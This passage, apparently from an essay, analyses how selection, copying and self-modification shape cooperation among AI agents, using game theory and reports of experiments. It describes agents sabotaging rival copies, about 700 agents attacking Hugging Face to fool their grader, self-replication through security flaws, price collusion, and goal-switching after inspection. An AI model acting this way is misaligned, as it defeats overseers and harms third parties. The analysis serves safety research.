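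They add that commercial competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete on safety, and security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But airline passengers have a strong interest in their own plane being safe, whereas a user gains when their agent cheats a supplier. Such cheating is more like pollution, which customers may tolerate if it makes the product cheaper.

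### Choosing agents that please their owners

The economist Tyler Cowen found Hendrycks's argument too loose to support its conclusion. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked for a formal model with two assumptions. The first was that people will spread the AIs that please them, at least early on. Cowen himself doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires. The second was that people can use contracts to give AIs an incentive to work well, and can stop investing in those that don't.

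The donation game is a rough version of such a model. Suppose 60% of users would never keep an agent that cheats others, while the other 40% copy whichever agent earns the most. Exploiters take over among the 40% but spread no further. If the remaining agents help everyone, they average 0.8 points per meeting, while the exploiters average 1.8.

The scruples of the 60% protect cooperation as long as these users can survive earning 1 point less per meeting. If the users are companies that go bankrupt when their rivals earn more, competition starts to remove the scrupulous companies, along with their agents. Hendrycks's pessimism is more convincing in a market like this than in one where users can survive earning less.

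Contracts can reverse the exploiters' advantage. If a court detected 10% of defections and fined the agent's owner 20 points for each, a defection would gain the owner 1 point but lose an average of 2 in fines. Owners would then drop agents that always defect. A calculating agent would still gain by defecting wherever the chance of detection was below 5%. Under Cowen's assumptions, contracts can stop open exploitation, but they don't give intrinsic cooperators an advantage over calculators.

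### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. In breeder scenarios, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that in ecosystem scenarios, even very simple replicators reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception.

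Tierra, one of their examples, is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody gives the programs a goal, and parasites evolve among them. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It uses a language model to rewrite coding agents, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of agents from which it produces more. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still choose the coding tests that determine which agents are used to produce new ones.

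He published a shorter version as a commentary in the same journal in July 2026. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how much protection breeding provides in the meantime.

Müller and colleagues point out that farmers select cattle for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect the farmer's control over the herd. Developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. That example is only partly reassuring, because a chess program can only choose moves, while many AI agents can write code and use the internet.

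They also disagree about what happens when many people select among AIs. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then favour the versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour those that evade filters. Müller and colleagues compare this to an ecology. Boudry compares it to many breeders with different tastes, which should make it less likely that all AIs evolve in one selfish direction. In Boudry's view, any harm would come from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes.

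That distinction matters less for cooperation than for whether AIs will acquire a drive to survive. A fraudster who copies the most effective swindling agent spreads exploitation just as surely as blind selection would.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also report that AI systems have already replicated without being explicitly told to, and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies of themselves. Replication is one requirement for evolution, but it isn't enough by itself. The copies must also vary, and some variants must spread more than others. Müller and colleagues want regulation before the danger becomes obvious.

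In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, because people lose the benefits of the technology. He notes that for thousands of years dog breeders also judged only behaviour and appearance. In his view, apparent deception by language models imitates human writing and serves no interest of the model's own, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whom it deceives. But deception can spread even if agents have no interest in deceiving anyone. If agents that hide their defections keep their customers and honest ones lose them, users will end up with more agents that hide their defections.

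Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them, and that they would be hard to eliminate.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that imperfect control over reproduction can make matters worse because it selects most strongly for the ability to escape. Suppose 100 of a million runaway copies can evade deletion. A purge that deletes 99.9% of the others leaves about 1,000 non-evaders, so evaders rise from 0.01% of the population to 9%. If the survivors all multiply at the same rate, a second purge raises the evaders' share to 99%.

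Boudry expects obedient AIs to hunt feral ones in an arms race that neither side wins permanently, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

The two scenarios leave room for several kinds of selector, and each would reward different traits.

| What decides which agents multiply | What it rewards | Likely effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Users who copy whatever earns most | Profit for the owner | Strategic cooperation, with exploitation where it is safe |
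| Developers who test for good conduct | Passing the tests | Cooperation in situations that resemble a test |
| Platforms that profit from attention | Holding users' interest | Depends on which other traits make an agent engaging |
| Nobody, because agents copy themselves | Gaining computing power and evading deletion | Cooperation with useful partners, and parasitism on others |

### A trait that nobody priced

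Breeders may also change traits that they never meant to select. This happened in a simulated market where Pilgrim and colleagues tested selection. Its 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong.

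One version of the market charged 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that an agent wrote. Agents used an average of 309 tokens in the first round. At that rate, an agent would lose 209 units per round and go bankrupt in the fifth. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a rewritten prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, although the market never rewarded or penalised accuracy.

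In another version, tokens were free and each wrong answer carried a fine of 500 units, so an agent needed to get 80% of its answers right to break even. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so they could not have planned to cut corners. Prompts that told agents to show no working survived because they saved tokens, although agents that showed no working made more mistakes. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

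The Price equation, a general description of how traits change under selection, shows what happened. If *w* is the number of successors an agent leaves and *z* is the value of some trait, the average value of the trait changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

The first term is the effect of selection, which depends on whether agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is the effect of changes made during copying. In the token market, agents that wrote less had a higher *w*. Accuracy correlated with token use at 0.82, so accurate agents left fewer successors and the first term was negative for accuracy.

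Pilgrim and colleagues estimated the effect of copying alone by removing agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change wasn't statistically significant over ten runs. If rewriting the prompts had any effect, it made agents more accurate, so it can't explain the collapse in the token market.

Boudry and Friederich's distinction between breeding and blind selection is hard to apply here. People designed the payment rule, but nobody chose agents for their inaccuracy or noticed it in time to intervene. A real customer would probably notice that 90% of the answers were wrong, but is less likely to notice a change in how their agents treat other people's agents.

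### Cooperation as a by-product

Cooperativeness could change in the same way as accuracy. Suppose cooperative agents use more tokens because they negotiate for longer, and as a result leave 10% fewer successors per generation than other agents. If they start as half the population, they will make up about 26% after ten generations and 11% after twenty, even if no user objects to cooperation.

Charging for tokens would also make reading a partner's record more expensive, so more agents would skip the check that keeps exploiters out. It might at first look as if agents had become more generous, because fewer would refuse to help anyone.

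The effect could also be the opposite. In Bear and Rand's model, successful agents cooperated by habit and used deliberation to find chances to defect, so penalising deliberation would favour cooperation. This depends on what an agent does when it doesn't deliberate. The recent models in *CoopEval* mostly defected even when they didn't explain their reasoning, so charging them for tokens would probably shorten their reasoning without making them cooperate.

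Selecting agents that please users might also make the agents more considerate towards each other, if the same dispositions govern how they treat users and other agents. Pilgrim and colleagues cite evidence that traits of language models can be linked in unexpected ways, but their examples are discouraging. Training models to write insecure code made them behave badly in unrelated situations, and training them to win an audience's approval increased harmful behaviour.

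The experiment can't show whether cooperation would rise or fall, because the agents never interacted. It used one model and one kind of task, chosen because the link between working and accuracy was already known. Breeders who wanted to keep cooperation would have to measure and reward it directly, as the other market did with accuracy.

### Partners with nothing to offer

Agents that learn to cooperate with each other may still disregard people. In most of the models so far, cooperating benefits an agent because its partner can return the favour, leave or punish. An agent has no such incentive to cooperate with a person who can do none of these things.

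When an agent gives up 1 point to help a partner that can return 3, reciprocity needs only a one-third chance that the two will meet again. If the partner can return only 1.25 points, the chance must be above 80%. If the partner can return less than 1, reciprocity fails no matter how often they meet.

Hendrycks expects AIs that far exceed human abilities to gain little from cooperating with people, just as people gain little from ravens and rarely cooperate with them. He argues that groups made up only of AIs would outcompete groups that included people, and that kin selection, which favours helping relatives, would favour AIs that help other AIs. He also doesn't think greater intelligence would reliably make AIs moral. It would protect people only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for people, and AIs chose to follow them. An AI that concluded it should maximise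 total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

Besides their labour, people may be able to offer AI agents the chance to be copied. As long as people control copying, an agent has to please them to have successors, even if it does every job better than they do. This protects the people who own or choose agents more than it protects everyone else, and the protection ends if agents can copy themselves.

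According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest a deeper form of dependence, in which people and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual, like the two microbes that merged to form complex cells. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes one way this could happen, with children inheriting AI devices that contain copies of what their parents' devices had learned. Such an AI would leave successors only if its family did, so harming the family would harm its own line. Hendrycks also considers making AIs depend on human wellbeing, but he expects AIs to evolve ways around this restriction, because those without it would be more efficient.

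Other AIs might also protect people. Hendrycks proposes a coalition of AIs and people that would restrain selfish agents, though he warns that its AI members could collude against people. Agents could also refuse to deal with any agent that mistreats people. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can sustain almost any rule once enough agents enforce it, and such a rule could protect those without power.

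A cooperative agent might have a practical reason to follow this rule. If a potential partner helps someone who can't repay it while believing that nobody is watching, it is probably not a calculator. But a parochial agent could fail this test and still be a reliable partner to its own type.

Without these protections, concern for the powerless could still last a long time if it took few resources. Suppose one deal in a thousand involves a person who can't repay, and helping that person takes 1 point. Caring agents would fall behind by 0.001 points per deal on average, and indifferent agents would need about 9,200 units of time to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns, though, that people and AI systems share resources that an efficient replicator would eventually divert. If caring agents earned 2 points per deal and had to leave a tenth of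 that to people, they would fall behind by 0.2 points per deal, and indifferent agents would make the same gain in about 46 units of time.

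## Copying

Copying an agent also copies its values, so an agent that helps its copies helps spread the values that made it helpful. Kin selection in biology is a weaker version of this effect, in which animals evolve to help relatives because relatives often carry the same genes.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that a gene that makes an animal help its relatives becomes more common if *rb* > *c*. Here *b* and *c* are again the benefit and cost of helping, and *r* is relatedness, which measures how much more likely the relative is than a random member of the population to carry the gene. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives 3 to the relative, *r* must exceed 1/3, so we would expect animals to help full siblings but not half-siblings.

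Exact copies have the maximum relatedness, 1, so the rule becomes *b* > *c*. A copy should give up 1 point even if another copy gains only 1.01. A first cousin would have to gain more than 8 to justify the same sacrifice. An animal's cells, which are nearly exact copies of each other, make an extreme sacrifice of this kind. Almost all of them leave no descendants in the next generation and support the few egg or sperm cells that do.

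### Same code, different users

Copies of an agent may still have conflicting interests. Two copies of a purchasing agent might both aim to get "my user" the lowest price, but bid against each other for the same stock because they have different users. Copies also form different memories as they work, so one may distrust a supplier that the other trusts.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a severe conflict of this kind. Researchers asked three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, for example by disabling their accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or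 never reached a settlement.

Teams of agents face obstacles besides conflicting interests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single agent that served everyone. In one test, the users shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent. However, many agents in the larger teams never acted, and teams did better with a leader that had no jobs of its own. The Opus 5 agents never cancelled or shrank each other's jobs without consent, but the GPT and Qwen agents often did.

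For selection, two agents are related to the extent that they share whatever makes them helpful. If that is the weights, all copies share it, whoever they work for. If it is the prompt, two agents with identical weights may be no more related than strangers. A user could create an exploiter that looks like a relative by telling a cooperative model to accept help without returning any.

Copies of a model may also work for different users. When one copy gives up 1 point and another gains 3, the two together gain 2, but the first copy's user has lost 1 and may replace that copy. The model benefits reliably only if the copies take turns helping or one owner receives all their earnings.

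### Helping everyone or only copies

Suppose a few copies of an agent that helps everyone enter a population of exploiters. Each copy earns 2 points when it meets another copy and −1 when it meets an exploiter. If a share *s* of its encounters are with copies, it averages 2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1 points. Most exploiters never meet a helper, so they average about 0. The copies therefore do better than most exploiters only if more than about a third of their encounters are with each other. At one half, a copy averages 0.5 points, and at one quarter it averages −0.25.

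Making more copies of a cooperative agent isn't enough, because exploiters may also meet them more often. Once the copies are common, they keep their advantage only if assortment stays above one third. Assortment could stay that high in a company whose agents work mostly with each other, but this is less likely in an open marketplace.

An agent that helps only recognised copies of itself doesn't need to make up a minimum share of the population to survive. It earns 2 points from each copy and 0 from everyone else, so even two copies among a million exploiters outscore the exploiters if the two copies meet. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and prompt would be enough to recognise a copy.

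But such an agent is parochial, like the loyal types in Wang and Wu's matching model. It refuses to help equally cooperative agents from other developers. If a population contains ten equally common lineages, each descended from a different original agent, and every agent helps only its own lineage, agents average 0.2 points per meeting instead of 2. Larger lineages also have an advantage. If two lineages make up 60% and 40% of the population, they average 1.2 and 0.8 points, so the larger one will take over even though both are equally cooperative.

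Lineages can do better by helping each other. Suppose there are three equally common lineages, two of which help each other's members as well as their own. Those two average 1.33 points, while the third, which helps only its own members, averages 0.67. Helping only copies can start cooperation among exploiters, but broader cooperation earns more once other cooperators are present.

### Starting with a thousand copies

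A new mutation in nature usually starts with one individual, but a developer can release thousands of copies of a new agent on the same day. This helps conditional cooperators that lose to exploiters when rare but beat them once they exceed some share of the population. The table uses thresholds from earlier examples to show how many copies each side would need to displace 1,000 of the other, if agents meet at random.

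| How cooperators protect themselves | Share they need | Cooperators needed against 1,000 exploiters | Exploiters needed against 1,000 cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, with 10% of exploiters passing as cooperators | 6.25% | 67 | 15,001 |
| Tit-for-tat, with four rounds on average | 16.7% | 201 | 5,001 |
| Recognition, with 30% passing | 25% | 334 | 3,001 |
| Recognition, with 50% passing | 62.5% | 1,667 | 601 |

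A lone tit-for-tat player among exploiters falls behind, but if a developer released 201 copies, they could start to take over the population. Cooperators that help everyone and meet other agents at random could not take over, however many copies were released.

Developers of exploiters can also release copies in bulk, but when cooperators recognise exploiters well, this takes so many copies that it may not be worthwhile. If half of all exploiters pass as cooperators, exploiters need fewer copies than cooperators do, and the outcome may depend on which side can pay for more computers.

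Anyone can copy a successful exploiter as quickly as a successful cooperator. Suppose an exploiter finds a new way to pass as a cooperator, and its owner starts 5,000 copies. If each copy completes one deal before the first victim's complaint reaches other cooperators, the copies take 15,000 points in total, compared with 3 for a single exploiter. Once somebody identifies one copy, cooperators can refuse all identical ones, so the owner has a reason to make each copy slightly different.

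### Cooperating with an agent that thinks alike

Copies may cooperate even if each cares only about its own payoff. If two agents are certain to make the same choice in a one-off donation game, they each earn 2 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. Evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, therefore recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice. It recommends defecting, because neither agent's choice changes the other's.

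*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) models agents that are similar but not identical. When an agent considers changing its choice, it assumes its partner will make the same change with probability *s*. In the donation game, an agent that switches from mutual defection to cooperation then expects 3*s* − 1 points, so it should switch if *s* is above one third. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold for relatedness, but *s* measures how similarly two agents decide, regardless of their descent.

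Nine language models played a single prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar they were to their partner. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity but never above that.

Despite the paper's title, the models' explanations showed little concern for their own kind. The explanations mostly referred to each model's own payoff and hardly ever to the total payoff. Similarity therefore seems to have given strategic agents a reason to cooperate.

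An agent could exploit this reasoning by faking a high similarity score. It could collect 3 points from each partner that believed the score, so selection would favour faking unless agents learned to check where scores came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the score even when the researchers told them it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Models also tended to judge other models very similar to themselves after reading those models' reasoning. Kundu and colleagues add that exact copies are rare in practice, because they need the same instructions and surrounding software as well as the same model.

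Being told that a partner is a copy doesn't always make an agent more generous. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), models played a repeated public goods game against different models but were told they were playing against themselves. When both players had instructions to prioritise the common good, all four models contributed less than when they were told they were playing "another AI agent". The average drop ranged from 0.4 to 2.8 points out of 10. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons, the differences were all below half a point, and one was an increase.

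Similarity can also cause failures. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that knowledge of a shared identity helped models when they needed to make the same choice but could hurt them when they needed to make different ones. Two copies might take the same half of a job, for example, and leave the other half undone. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, the agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's payoff.

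### Groups that sacrifice their members

Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that easy copying would favour emulations willing to die for their group. Emulations are programs that imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. He called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members would sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

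Such a group could be unusually productive because its members would accept deletion, whereas emulations that cared about their own survival would rather escape. The group could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might increase output several times over on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest.

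Saved copies would also make loyalty more reliable. The group could test one emulation thoroughly, and every new copy would start with the same motives. Experience might change those motives later, so members would agree to be deleted after a limited time. This would also prevent, at least within the group, the gradual loss of vigilance that lets exploiters into a population of reciprocators.

Shulman expected competition to spread these groups. Owners would keep adding emulations until wages barely covered the cost of the computers needed to run them. Suppose running an emulation costs 10 points a day and most emulations earn exactly 10. A lineage that earns 11 can bid the price of computing up to 10.5 and still grow, while its rivals can no longer afford to run. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them, so Shulman thought superorganisms would predominate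 unless some form of global governance restrained the competition.

The argument applies less directly to present AI agents. Companies already routinely start and discard instances of language models. If no competing agent resists deletion, being willing to accept it gives no lineage an advantage. That willingness would become an advantage if some agents began to value their own survival.

Members of a superorganism are intrinsic cooperators because they put the group's aims above their own existence, but the group need not be kind to outsiders. Shulman imagined a war between a superorganism and a society of self-concerned individuals. Either side could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. A 90% chance of death should deter the self-concerned individuals. The superorganism could replace its dead with new copies, so its members' selflessness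 would make it more dangerous.

Copying can therefore replace exploitation by individuals with exploitation by groups. Copies can cooperate at outsiders' expense without caring about each other. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, three to eight agents competed to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

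Groups may find some kinds of cooperation easier than individuals do. Two large groups might deal with each other thousands of times, and each could hold the other responsible for what any member does. Shulman suggested that rival superorganisms could enforce treaties using joint inspection teams that included copies from each side, any of which could raise the alarm. These arrangements would help only if both groups survived long enough to respond to a betrayal. If one could destroy the other in a single attack, the prospect of future dealings would not deter it.

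Copying strengthens intrinsic cooperation within a lineage but doesn't necessarily extend it to anyone else. If the saved agent also cares about outsiders, every new copy will too. But caring about outsiders will slow the lineage's growth if they have little to offer in return.

### Agents that gave up their own tasks

In July 2026, AI agents risked their own success for a group without being told to. OpenAI had given them separate cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how to fool the program they expected to score their work.

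In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, reports that some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. Some knew that their run would end before they could use the results. A strategic cooperator would have left these risky experiments to others. METR also found few explicit trades and noticed no agents trying to free ride.

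But the sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Several volunteers thought they had almost no chance of passing anyway, and other agents pressed some of them to go ahead. If an agent loses only 0.02 points by giving up its task and others gain 3 in total, Hamilton's rule can be satisfied even when *r* is below 1%. One agent called off its experiment because it thought the risk to its own task outweighed what the others would learn.

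The agents may also have been obedient rather than altruistic. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI thinks its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. An agent that gives up its task because another agent asks it to may not care about the group at all, and an exploiter could take advantage of it by giving it orders.

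It is also unclear whether shared descent mattered. The agents ran on several models, and some formed teams with others that had the same task. In a separate experiment, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* found that models broke rules about as often to save a human colleague from being fired as to save an AI agent from shutdown, which is evidence against a special loyalty to other AIs.

The agents' concern for each other, whatever its cause, rarely extended to outsiders. Of the 533 agents already active on their main message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but ethical doubts very rarely stopped them.

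## Agents that rewrite themselves and do not die

A copy starts out with the values of the original, but it doesn't have to keep them if it can edit itself. In nature, new types arise by mutations that occur regardless of their effects, whereas an agent that edits its own goals can predict what a change would do before making it. Software also doesn't age, so the same agent might go on editing, trading and accumulating resources indefinitely.

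### Why a cooperator would stay one

Suppose an intrinsically cooperative agent considers rewriting itself as an exploiter. It predicts that the new version would gain 3 points from each cooperative partner instead of 2, and that the partner would lose 1 instead of gaining 2. It has to judge this outcome by its current goals. If a partner's points matter as much to it as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 4 and exploitation only 2, so it rejects the edit even though exploiting would earn it more points.

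An agent that cares less about its partner may also decide to keep its values. If it gives each of its partner's points a weight *w*, it values cooperation at 2 + 2*w* and exploitation at 3 − *w*, so it keeps its values when *w* is above one third. Cooperating in a single meeting requires the same weight, so an agent that cares enough to do that will also keep its values.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals in this way. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If another agent talked it into wanting to burn them, it would work against everything it had wanted before.

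Omohundro describes a chess robot that records its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can change the number without playing. Similarly, an agent that wanted a high count of kind acts could edit the count and exploit everyone. But an agent that wants its partners to gain can't achieve that by editing a record.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, each action affects the world and selects the policy or goals the agent will use next. They concluded that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its edits and judges the future by its current goals. An agent that judged the future by its later goals could choose goals that are always satisfied.

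The proof assumes that the world doesn't respond to the edit itself. That assumption fails when agents can see each other's values, because partners treat cooperators and exploiters differently.

### Why an exploiter might reform

An exploiter earns 0 among conditional cooperators that recognise it. If it rewrites itself as one of them, they help it and it earns 2. The exploiter's goal is its own payoff, so the edit is an improvement by its own standards. The agent can thus give itself the recognisable conscience that, in Frank's account, people could benefit from but not simply decide to have.

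When recognition is imperfect, an exploiter does better by becoming a cooperator once the share of cooperators exceeds the threshold worked out earlier. That threshold is 6.25% when 10% of exploiters pass as cooperators. Above it, selection would still need many generations to replace the exploiters, but exploiters that can edit themselves could all switch as soon as they had done the calculation.

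If agents can easily install a visible conscience, partners will wonder why an agent hasn't done so, and might even suspect it for leaving its goals alone.

However, a payoff-maximising agent would choose the narrowest conscience that its partners accept. It would gain nothing by caring about people who can neither inspect it nor refuse to deal with it. An agent can also edit itself visibly for purposes other than cooperation. Omohundro credits Shulman with the point that an agent might give itself a taste for revenge, then reveal it to deter attackers.

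Competition for partners could push these changes further. If partners always prefer the agent whose goals put the most weight on loyalty, each agent gains by giving loyalty slightly more weight than its rivals do. After enough rounds, the agents may keep little of their original goals.

Similar pressures can change a cooperator. Omohundro (2013) suggests in *Rational agents have universal drives* that "criminal" systems might accept law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment, but also that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. Suppose an owner threatens to replace a cooperator with an exploiter unless it agrees to exploit one partner in ten. The cooperator has reason to agree, because by its own values, cooperating with the other nine is better than being replaced.

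A series of edits can also give an agent goals that the original version would have rejected. For example, an agent that cares about everybody might join a trading group and edit itself to care more about the group's members, expecting to use its higher earnings to help outsiders. The new version might then accept a ban on helping outsiders because the ban benefits members. The agent could prevent this by blocking later edits that conflict with its original goals, but other members would then have less reason to trust its new loyalty.

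### Changing back after inspection

A reformed exploiter earns 2 per meeting. It could earn more by reforming only until its partner had finished inspecting it.

| What the agent does | Its payoff | Its partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stays an exploiter | 0 | 0 |
| Becomes a cooperator and remains one | 2 | 2 |
| Becomes a cooperator, passes inspection and changes back | 3 | −1 |

An agent that has really become a cooperator won't want to change back, for the same reason that any other cooperator wouldn't want to become an exploiter. But while it was still an exploiter, it might have arranged to be changed back later, by setting a timer or telling another program to restore a saved copy of its old goals. The reformed agent might search its own code for such traps, but searching uses resources and might miss one.

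Suppose a share *t* of the agents that pass inspection will change back before the deal. Helping one of them earns a partner 2 − 3*t* points on average, so the partner should help only if *t* is below two thirds. But changing back earns an agent 1 extra point whatever *t* is, so every payoff-maximising agent has a reason to do it. Once these agents make up more than two thirds of those that pass, partners refuse everyone, even those that pass inspection, and agents that were always cooperative also earn 0.

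Inspection therefore has to come with a commitment that lasts until the agent has done its part. For example, a trusted third party could run the agent's code and block changes during the deal, or the agent could leave a deposit of more than 1 point, which it would lose by defecting. But a deposit works just as well for an agent with no conscience, as long as someone can detect the defection.

Repeated inspections help if the agent can change back only once. Suppose it expects 30 more deals, its victims can't warn anyone, and all its partners will abandon it after one failed inspection. It earns 60 points by staying honest. If it changes back right after an inspection and cheats, it earns 3 points per deal until the next inspection, so cheating earns more only if that inspection is more than 20 deals away.

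An agent that can switch from cooperator to defector and back will be a cooperator at every scheduled inspection, so its partners need surprise checks. As with bad records, the checks must be frequent enough that the expected loss from being caught exceeds the 1 point gained by defecting.

Self-modification also weakens the threat of a bad record. An agent can defect, rewrite itself and truthfully say that it has changed. Its next partner then does better to cooperate, which earns 2 points, than to refuse, which earns 0. But if everyone forgives reformed agents immediately, an agent can defect and then reform without penalty. Partners could instead treat reformed agents as newcomers, whose dues of 3 points exceed the 1 point gained by defecting.

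### Drift, failed edits and owners

Agents won't always foresee what their edits will do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that Everitt and colleagues' reassuring result does not hold for imperfectly rational agents, such as those that sometimes choose the wrong action, have slightly misaligned goals, misunderstand their environment or discount the future wrongly. Self-modification can make their performance deteriorate exponentially, and can gradually misalign an agent that began with the right goals.

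Suppose each edit has a 1% chance of weakening an agent's concern for others without anyone noticing. After 100 edits, only about 37% of agents would still have their original concern. The others would not want to restore it, because they would judge any repair by their new goals. If a saved copy of the original agent reviewed every edit and caught nine out of ten of these errors, about 90% of agents would keep their original concern.

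*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that an agent that can change how it learns, or which edits it accepts, may maintain its short-term performance while making later corrections less effective. For example, a trading agent might continue to treat its usual partners well but stop learning from complaints, and nobody would notice until it mistreated a partner in an unfamiliar kind of deal.

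Owners can also change an agent's values even when the agent has reasons to keep them. Safety researchers often want agents to be corrigible, which means accepting correction from the people responsible for them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes goals that give an agent no incentive to resist updates. A corrigible cooperator wouldn't stop its owner from turning it into an exploiter, so it would cooperate only as long as its owner wanted it to.

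The paper also considers how to remove incentives for an agent to change its own goal. Under its definition, a goal encourages tampering if the agent acts differently because having a different goal would bring better results, as judged by the current one. The exploiter that reforms to earn 2 instead of 0 fits this definition. If designers removed the incentives both to defend a goal and to change it, a cooperator would not defend its values, an exploiter would not reform on its own initiative, and both decisions would again belong to the owner.

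### What agents can rewrite in 2026

Today's self-improving agents mostly edit the text and code around a language model. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes systems that rewrite their own prompts, logic and harness (the software that runs the model and gives it tools). In a recent design called Hyperagents, an agent can also edit the procedure that produces its next edits. These systems don't change the model's weights, so they can't directly rewrite dispositions that come from training.

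Liang and colleagues gave a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 a short statement of values, then let it improve its own programs and tools over 15 sessions. They tested four groups of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of what people care about. Agents told to value openness to change scored higher across six tasks than agents with no stated values, and those told to value conservation scored lower. In most of the experiments, the researchers' software restored the original statement before every session.

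On one programming-contest problem, agents could also revise their values. Performance differences between the groups shrank to about a third of their earlier size. Agents that started with the best-performing values did worse than before, while those that started with the worst did better. The value statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task.

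This is some evidence that present agents don't protect values written in their prompts, although Omohundro's argument predicts that they would. But the agents may have treated the statements as advice about the task, and they had reason to improve that advice. The experiment didn't test whether they would defend a disposition from their training.

The task had no partners to cooperate with either. In the main experiment, agents given "self-transcendence" values, which include concern for others' welfare, scored slightly below agents with no stated values across the six tasks. They would lose about 62% of pairings with agents given "self-enhancement" values, which include power and achievement. An owner who kept whichever prompt scored best might therefore remove concern for others from a coding agent without considering how it treats anyone.

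Some developers want to restrict which goals an agent can edit. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a signed stack of goals with a permanent safety constitution at the top, followed by the agent's founding mission, its owner's goal, its aims for self-improvement and its current task. Lower levels can narrow higher ones but can't override them. The agent may adopt a smaller goal on its own only if the goal is measurable and reversible, has a time or budget limit, and needs no new permissions. Changing the founding mission requires the owner's approval.

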